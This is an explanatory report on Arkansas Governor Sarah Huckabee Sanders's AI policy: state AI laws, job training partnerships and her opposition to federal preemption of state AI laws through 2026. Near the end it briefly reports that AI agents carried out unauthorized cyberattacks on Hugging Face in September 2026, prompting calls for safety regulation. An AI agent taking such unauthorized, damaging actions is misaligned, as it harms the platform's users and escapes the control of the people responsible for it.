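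The safety report draws on federal policy from two administrations that disagreed about AI. The center wanted Arkansas to align with both the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both policies encouraged agencies to adopt AI under clear leadership, but Trump had revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so part of the proposed model was already out of date.

The state's public response mostly promised future action. In *Sanders Receives AI Center of Excellence Effectiveness and Safety Report*, an announcement from the Arkansas Governor's Office, Sanders called the recommendations a "priority list." Leslie Fisken, the cabinet secretary responsible for shared state services, said that Arkansas was "now prepared to carry this framework forward." The announcement named no chief AI officer and gave no timetable, and the draft policy's effective date was blank. Act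 848 of 2025 already required public entities to have a policy on the authorized use of AI.

### The AI laws of 2025

Three other acts that Sanders signed that year deal with AI outside government. News summaries have mixed up two of them, Acts 159 and 927, which have the same lead sponsors, Representative R. Scott Richardson and Senator J. Bryant. Patel, citing the governor's office, wrote in *AG Tim Griffin agrees with U.S Senate's decision* that Act 927 protects people's image and likeness, but it is Act 159 that does this.

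The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 159* (2025), approved on February 25, updates a 2016 law that gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. It extends the law's definitions of "photograph" and "likeness" to images made with AI, and defines "voice" to include a simulation that listeners can readily identify as a particular person. A company that used an AI copy of a singer's voice in an advertisement without permission could no longer argue that the singer had never recorded the words. Online services that don't know they are hosting such material remain exempt.

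The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 927* (2025), approved on April 21, sets rules for who owns AI-generated content and trained models. The person who gives a generative AI tool its instructions owns what it produces, provided that the content does not infringe someone else's rights. A person who supplies the data to train a model owns the trained model, if the data was lawfully acquired and no contract transfers ownership. When employees do either as part of their job and under their employer's direction, the employer is the owner.

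Act 927 could, for example, help settle a dispute between a company and an employee who used AI to design its logo. But someone who owns a wholly AI-generated image under the act may be unable to stop outsiders from copying it, because federal law governs copyright and requires a human author.

Act 977, which Sanders signed on April 22, makes it a crime to possess AI-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025), the bill that became the act, an image meets that standard if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual child. Prosecutors therefore don't have to find a real victim, which may be impossible when the image is AI-generated. The act exempts material viewed in lawful police investigations and in good-faith AI safety testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill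 to expand criminal offences*. Without the testing exemption, researchers could break the law if a model they were testing produced such images.

It is unclear how much credit Sanders deserves for these acts. She publicly called for the two social media laws before legislators passed them, and she created the AI Center of Excellence herself. Her signature on the AI acts shows that she approved of them, but not that they were her idea. The sponsors' names don't show whose idea they were either, because legislators also sponsored the bills she had proposed. Act 977 had broad support, and Plural Policy's *HB 1877* (2025) lists 38 sponsors. Soon after she signed it, Congress took up the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which she opposed.

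### Training workers for an AI economy

By 2026 Sanders was also promoting AI as a way to help people find work. On June 25, Arkansas became one of the first four state partners of RAISE US, a nonpartisan organization that aims to prepare workers for the changes AI will bring to their jobs. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was President Biden's commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. The other three states were Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

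The organization is supporting Arkansas LAUNCH, an AI-powered service that directs students and jobseekers to training and careers linked to employers. Sanders said that "technology should empower people, not replace them" and that she wanted the partnership to become a national model, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are among the main backers of RAISE US, which hopes to raise $1 billion and had secured more than half by its launch. Sanders has spent years attacking "Big Tech," but mostly over what social media does to children, so working with AI companies on job training does not contradict her earlier criticism. That work does give the companies a role in shaping how states respond to job losses that their own products may cause. RAISE US has partly guarded against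 this by barring corporate money from its policy research.

The organization says it will judge its work by whether people get good jobs and keep them, a stricter test than training enrollment. It has since begun a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to identify policies that other states could adopt. The governors are due to see the findings in February 2027, according to the association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*.

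## The dispute over federal limits on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium did not include a national rule to replace the state laws, as federal preemption often does. Its supporters expected Congress to write one later.

The House text covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an account of an open letter from 260 state legislators. Automated decision systems include software that scores, sorts or recommends, so the text applied to much more than chatbots. It exempted laws meant to help companies deploy AI, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and any provision that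 carried a criminal penalty.

Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, which a state would lose if it enforced its AI laws. The draft added $500 million to the federal broadband program, but its wording probably put the program's full $42.5 billion at risk, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium. Arkansas's allotment was about $1 billion. The Senate parliamentarian's ruling limited the condition to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025).

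In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that cut the term from ten years to five. It would also have exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's likenesses, as long as they did not unduly burden AI. Sanders had already publicly opposed the ten-year version.

### Sanders's case

Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, presented her objection as a friendly correction in *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, published in the Washington Post on June 26, 2025. She called herself a "strong supporter of the president," praised the bill's tax cuts and border security measures, and attributed the moratorium to Congress instead of Trump.

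Her main argument was that AI would change over the next decade in ways nobody could predict, and that Americans would be at risk until legislators set basic rules. She didn't trust Congress to set them, because its "glacial movement" on social media suggested to her that industry lobbying would paralyze it on AI too. But states had already acted, and she cited Arkansas's new laws on ownership, likenesses and sexually explicit images.

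She also objected on principle, writing that taking away every state's right to regulate AI was "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned," because states were supposed to be "laboratories of democracy." She accepted that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China and shared her opponents' goal of winning it, but said the country could not sacrifice its own people's health and safety to do so.

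The next day she and 16 of the 26 other Republican governors sent a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The letter repeats much of her op-ed but leaves out the gibe about Congress's slowness. Instead, the governors complained that Congress was "burying" the provision in a large bill "without a thoughtful public debate," according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. They also cited a Utah law that requires companies to disclose when someone is dealing with an AI.

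### The case for one national rule

On the other side, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" in a November 2025 post and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise added that AI was attracting massive new investment and that conflicting state limits could drive that investment elsewhere.

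Cruz has compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, which he says flourished because Washington regulated it lightly. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a constitutional argument that bears more directly on Sanders's position. A company may design a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and sell it in all fifty. Sacks argued that this is interstate commerce, which the founders gave Congress the power to regulate.

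Existing state laws show what a patchwork of rules could look like. Insurance Journal (2025) described a Colorado law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, and California laws that require companies to disclose their training data, help people detect AI-generated content and plan for catastrophic risks. A large developer can afford lawyers to handle these requirements, but a start-up may not. Companies also prefer to build one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state could in practice set the rules for everyone.

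Sanders's appeal to federalism faces a real problem if California's rules shape the AI models that people in Arkansas use, because Arkansas voters never approved those rules. This objection applies to state rules on how companies build AI, but it has much less force against the Arkansas laws she was defending, which mostly concern what people do with it.

### Would the moratorium have blocked Arkansas's laws?

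Sanders wrote in her op-ed that the moratorium would leave Arkansas and other states "unable to ban AI child pornography" for ten years. The House text does not support this claim, because it exempted criminal penalties and Act 977 is a criminal law. The act also punishes people for possessing images and does not regulate AI systems, so a court might have found that the moratorium did not apply to it. A 2003 federal law also bans computer-generated child pornography that is indistinguishable from images of a real child, and federal prosecutors could have gone on enforcing it.

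Under the Senate version, Arkansas could have kept all its AI laws by turning down the money. That would have been fairly easy if the state risked only its share of the $500 million, an average of $10 million per state, but very hard if it risked its whole broadband allotment. Adams (2025), in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, distinguished the House's outright ban from the Senate's funding condition. Sanders described only a ban in her op-ed, which was published when the Senate version was the current one.

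It is less clear whether a moratorium would have blocked the other two acts. Act 159 extends an older law on likenesses to AI copies, and a company could have argued that the extension singles out AI. Act 927 assigns ownership of AI-generated content and trained models but prohibits nothing, so a moratorium would have had little to block.

The Arkansas law most at risk was probably Act 901, which Sanders didn't mention. It let parents sue platforms over algorithms that the companies knew would cause certain harms to users. An algorithm that picks the next video looks a lot like an automated decision system, and the act relied on civil lawsuits. The governors' Utah example was also stronger than the Arkansas ones, because a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of AI is plainly a regulation of AI. Sanders was right that the moratorium would have blocked ordinary consumer protections,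 but she chose the wrong law as her example.

### Speed and the cost of a patchwork

Arkansas enacted its three AI laws within a few months in 2025. Congress is usually slower, and Sanders's example of social media is fair, but Congress can act quickly when a harm is easy to condemn. In May 2025, a month before her op-ed, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent.

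On harder questions, events have so far supported Sanders's prediction that Congress would fail to act. In September 2026, more than a year after she made it, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a relatively weak one on electricity costs. But a state law passed quickly may still protect nobody, as Arkansas's blocked social media laws show.

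Trump and Scalise said a patchwork of state laws slows AI development but gave no figure for the harm, so their claim is harder to judge. Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote a New York bill requiring safety assessments from large developers, told Belanger that even industry groups opposed to the bill expected big companies to need only one extra employee to comply. Bores has an obvious interest in a low number, and an estimate for one law at a giant company is little help in predicting the burden of fifty laws on a small one.

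The California Attorney General's Office (2025) noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies despite its regulations. Most of these companies were there before the regulations, so this shows only that the rules have not driven them out. Stronger evidence suggests that state laws had not held back the leading companies by September 2026. That month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX called for a global slowdown in AI development, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. They probably would not have needed to ask for one if state rules were already slowing their work. The patchwork of state laws may still become costly as states add to it.

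Some supporters of preemption wanted it only for a limited time. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* presents a temporary pause as a way to establish federal leadership without fixing permanent rules too early. A pause addresses the worry about premature regulation but leaves open Sanders's question about who protects people in the meantime.

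### The 99–1 vote

The compromise collapsed when Blackburn turned against her own amendment. She said that it could let "Big Tech" continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should pass national protections before blocking state ones. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had failed.

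Sanders's office announced the result under the headline *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*. She called it "a monumental win for state leaders" and especially thanked Blackburn. Her office also said that Acts 159, 927 and 977 could now go into effect, which overstates the moratorium's threat to them.

The headline is literally true, since the vote followed her calls, but so many other people had called for the same thing that her own effect is hard to isolate. Forty attorneys general had written to Congress in May. Her own attorney general, Tim Griffin, was one of them, and in *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium* (Arkansas Attorney General's Office, 2025) he thanked Arkansas's senators, John Boozman and Tom Cotton, for their help. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had already promised to force a vote, as Sanders noted in her op-ed.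 Blackburn made the decisive move, and her stated reasons did not include the governors' letter.

Sanders can fairly claim to have organized the Republican governors. Her letter came four days before the vote and made it hard to dismiss opposition to the moratorium as a Democratic cause or as disloyalty to Trump. That probably made it easier for Republican senators to vote against the provision, though no available evidence shows that she changed a particular vote.

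### The defense bill and Trump's order

Trump had let Congress take the lead on preemption in the summer, but in November 2025 he took up the issue himself and asked Congress to put it in the NDAA, the annual defense policy bill, which lawmakers regard as must-pass. Cruz and Scalise circulated possible wording. Republicans divided again, and by early December the party's leaders had given up on adding preemption to the defense bill and were looking for another bill to attach it to.

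The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) and Belanger, citing The Hill, both named Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among the Republicans who opposed the attempt. Neither article quotes her. Her office's statement to the conservative Daily Signal was much milder than her words in June. Asked about the return of the ban, her office said she supported "President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and wanted both to beat China and to "protect Americans," according to Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*.

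She avoided the question in that reply. She had also praised Trump and talked about China in June, so the reply does not show that she had changed her mind. But in June she had said exactly what she wanted Congress to remove. She may have been less direct this time because she was opposing something Trump had personally demanded, in the same month that he endorsed her for a second term.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used other measures. The Next Web (2026) describes the main ones: the Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department would list the laws it considered burdensome, and states with such laws could lose federal broadband money.

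The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national AI law that would not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions covered much of what mattered to Sanders. Act 977 is about child safety, and her AI Center of Excellence's recommendations are about the state's own use of AI. Acts 159 and 927 are not as clearly protected, although neither resembles the laws that Trump's officials complained about most. Sanders's argument about AI child abuse material, already weak against the House's moratorium, had almost no force against this order, but her states' rights argument applied to the order as well as it had to the moratorium.

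The exemptions limited what the administration would propose to Congress, but not which state laws the task force could challenge or officials could lobby against. MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* reports that the White House pressed Utah legislators to drop a Republican bill on children's safety and AI transparency. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns against preemption, but MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* also reports that bills on the most advanced models stalled or changed under federal pressure in Nebraska, Florida and Utah, all states with Republican governors.

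### Preemption in 2026

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Fortune (2026) overlooked the Colorado case when it reported in June that the White House had shown no sign of carrying out its threat to go to court. It also reported that the White House had assured people it was not targeting laws that protect children and consumers.

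Congress tried again that month with a bipartisan House proposal that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The White House meanwhile proposed that, in return for preemption, Congress pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). This offer was more tempting for Sanders than the moratorium because age checks were at the center of her first social media law and Arkansas had already legislated on likenesses.

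Other Republican governors took public positions. DeSantis said that preemption without wider federal rules would be an "amnesty for Big Tech," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, who had signed Sanders's 2025 letter, had defended state AI laws in Washington in February. There is no known statement by Sanders on preemption from 2026, though she may have made one that drew little attention. The latest known comment from her side is her office's reply of December 2, 2025.

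In September 2026 several governors, apparently acting separately, asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI models. Cox published his letter on September 14, after AI agents carried out unauthorized cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He asked for independent evaluations of advanced models, mandatory reports of safety incidents and protection for employees who raise concerns. Virginia's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, wrote to congressional leaders the following week. Trump rejected the idea, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

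There is no evidence that Sanders joined these appeals. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists the 23 states whose attorneys general signed a similar letter on September 24. Arkansas is not among them, but that was Griffin's decision, not hers. Sanders was then running for re-election with Trump's endorsement, which would have been a reason to avoid the subject.

In November the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) proposed that the federal government deal with national and international risks while states remain free to protect their residents, a position close to the one Sanders had taken in 2025. According to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026), the four governors who led the work, including Cox, also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Sanders was not one of the four, and her view of the principles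 is not known.

### The dangers she names

Sanders's examples of harm from AI involve people misusing it against others. She most often cites AI-generated child sexual abuse material, followed by sexual images of real people and the use of someone's likeness without consent. In her op-ed, she warned of "bad actors in the AI industry" and predicted that AI would "drastically" change whole industries, jobs and ways of life. She also sees a Chinese lead in AI as a danger.

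Neither her op-ed nor the governors' letter mentions catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or a loss of human control over AI systems, and no other statement by her on the subject has turned up. The omission reflects the debate in June 2025 more than her current views, because both documents are more than a year older than the Hugging Face attacks that led Cox to write to Congress. Her argument for state power also fits these risks less well. Arkansas can prosecute a man for the images on his computer, but it has little control over a model that a company trains in another state. Cox, who shares her view of states' rights, asked Congress to deal with that problem.
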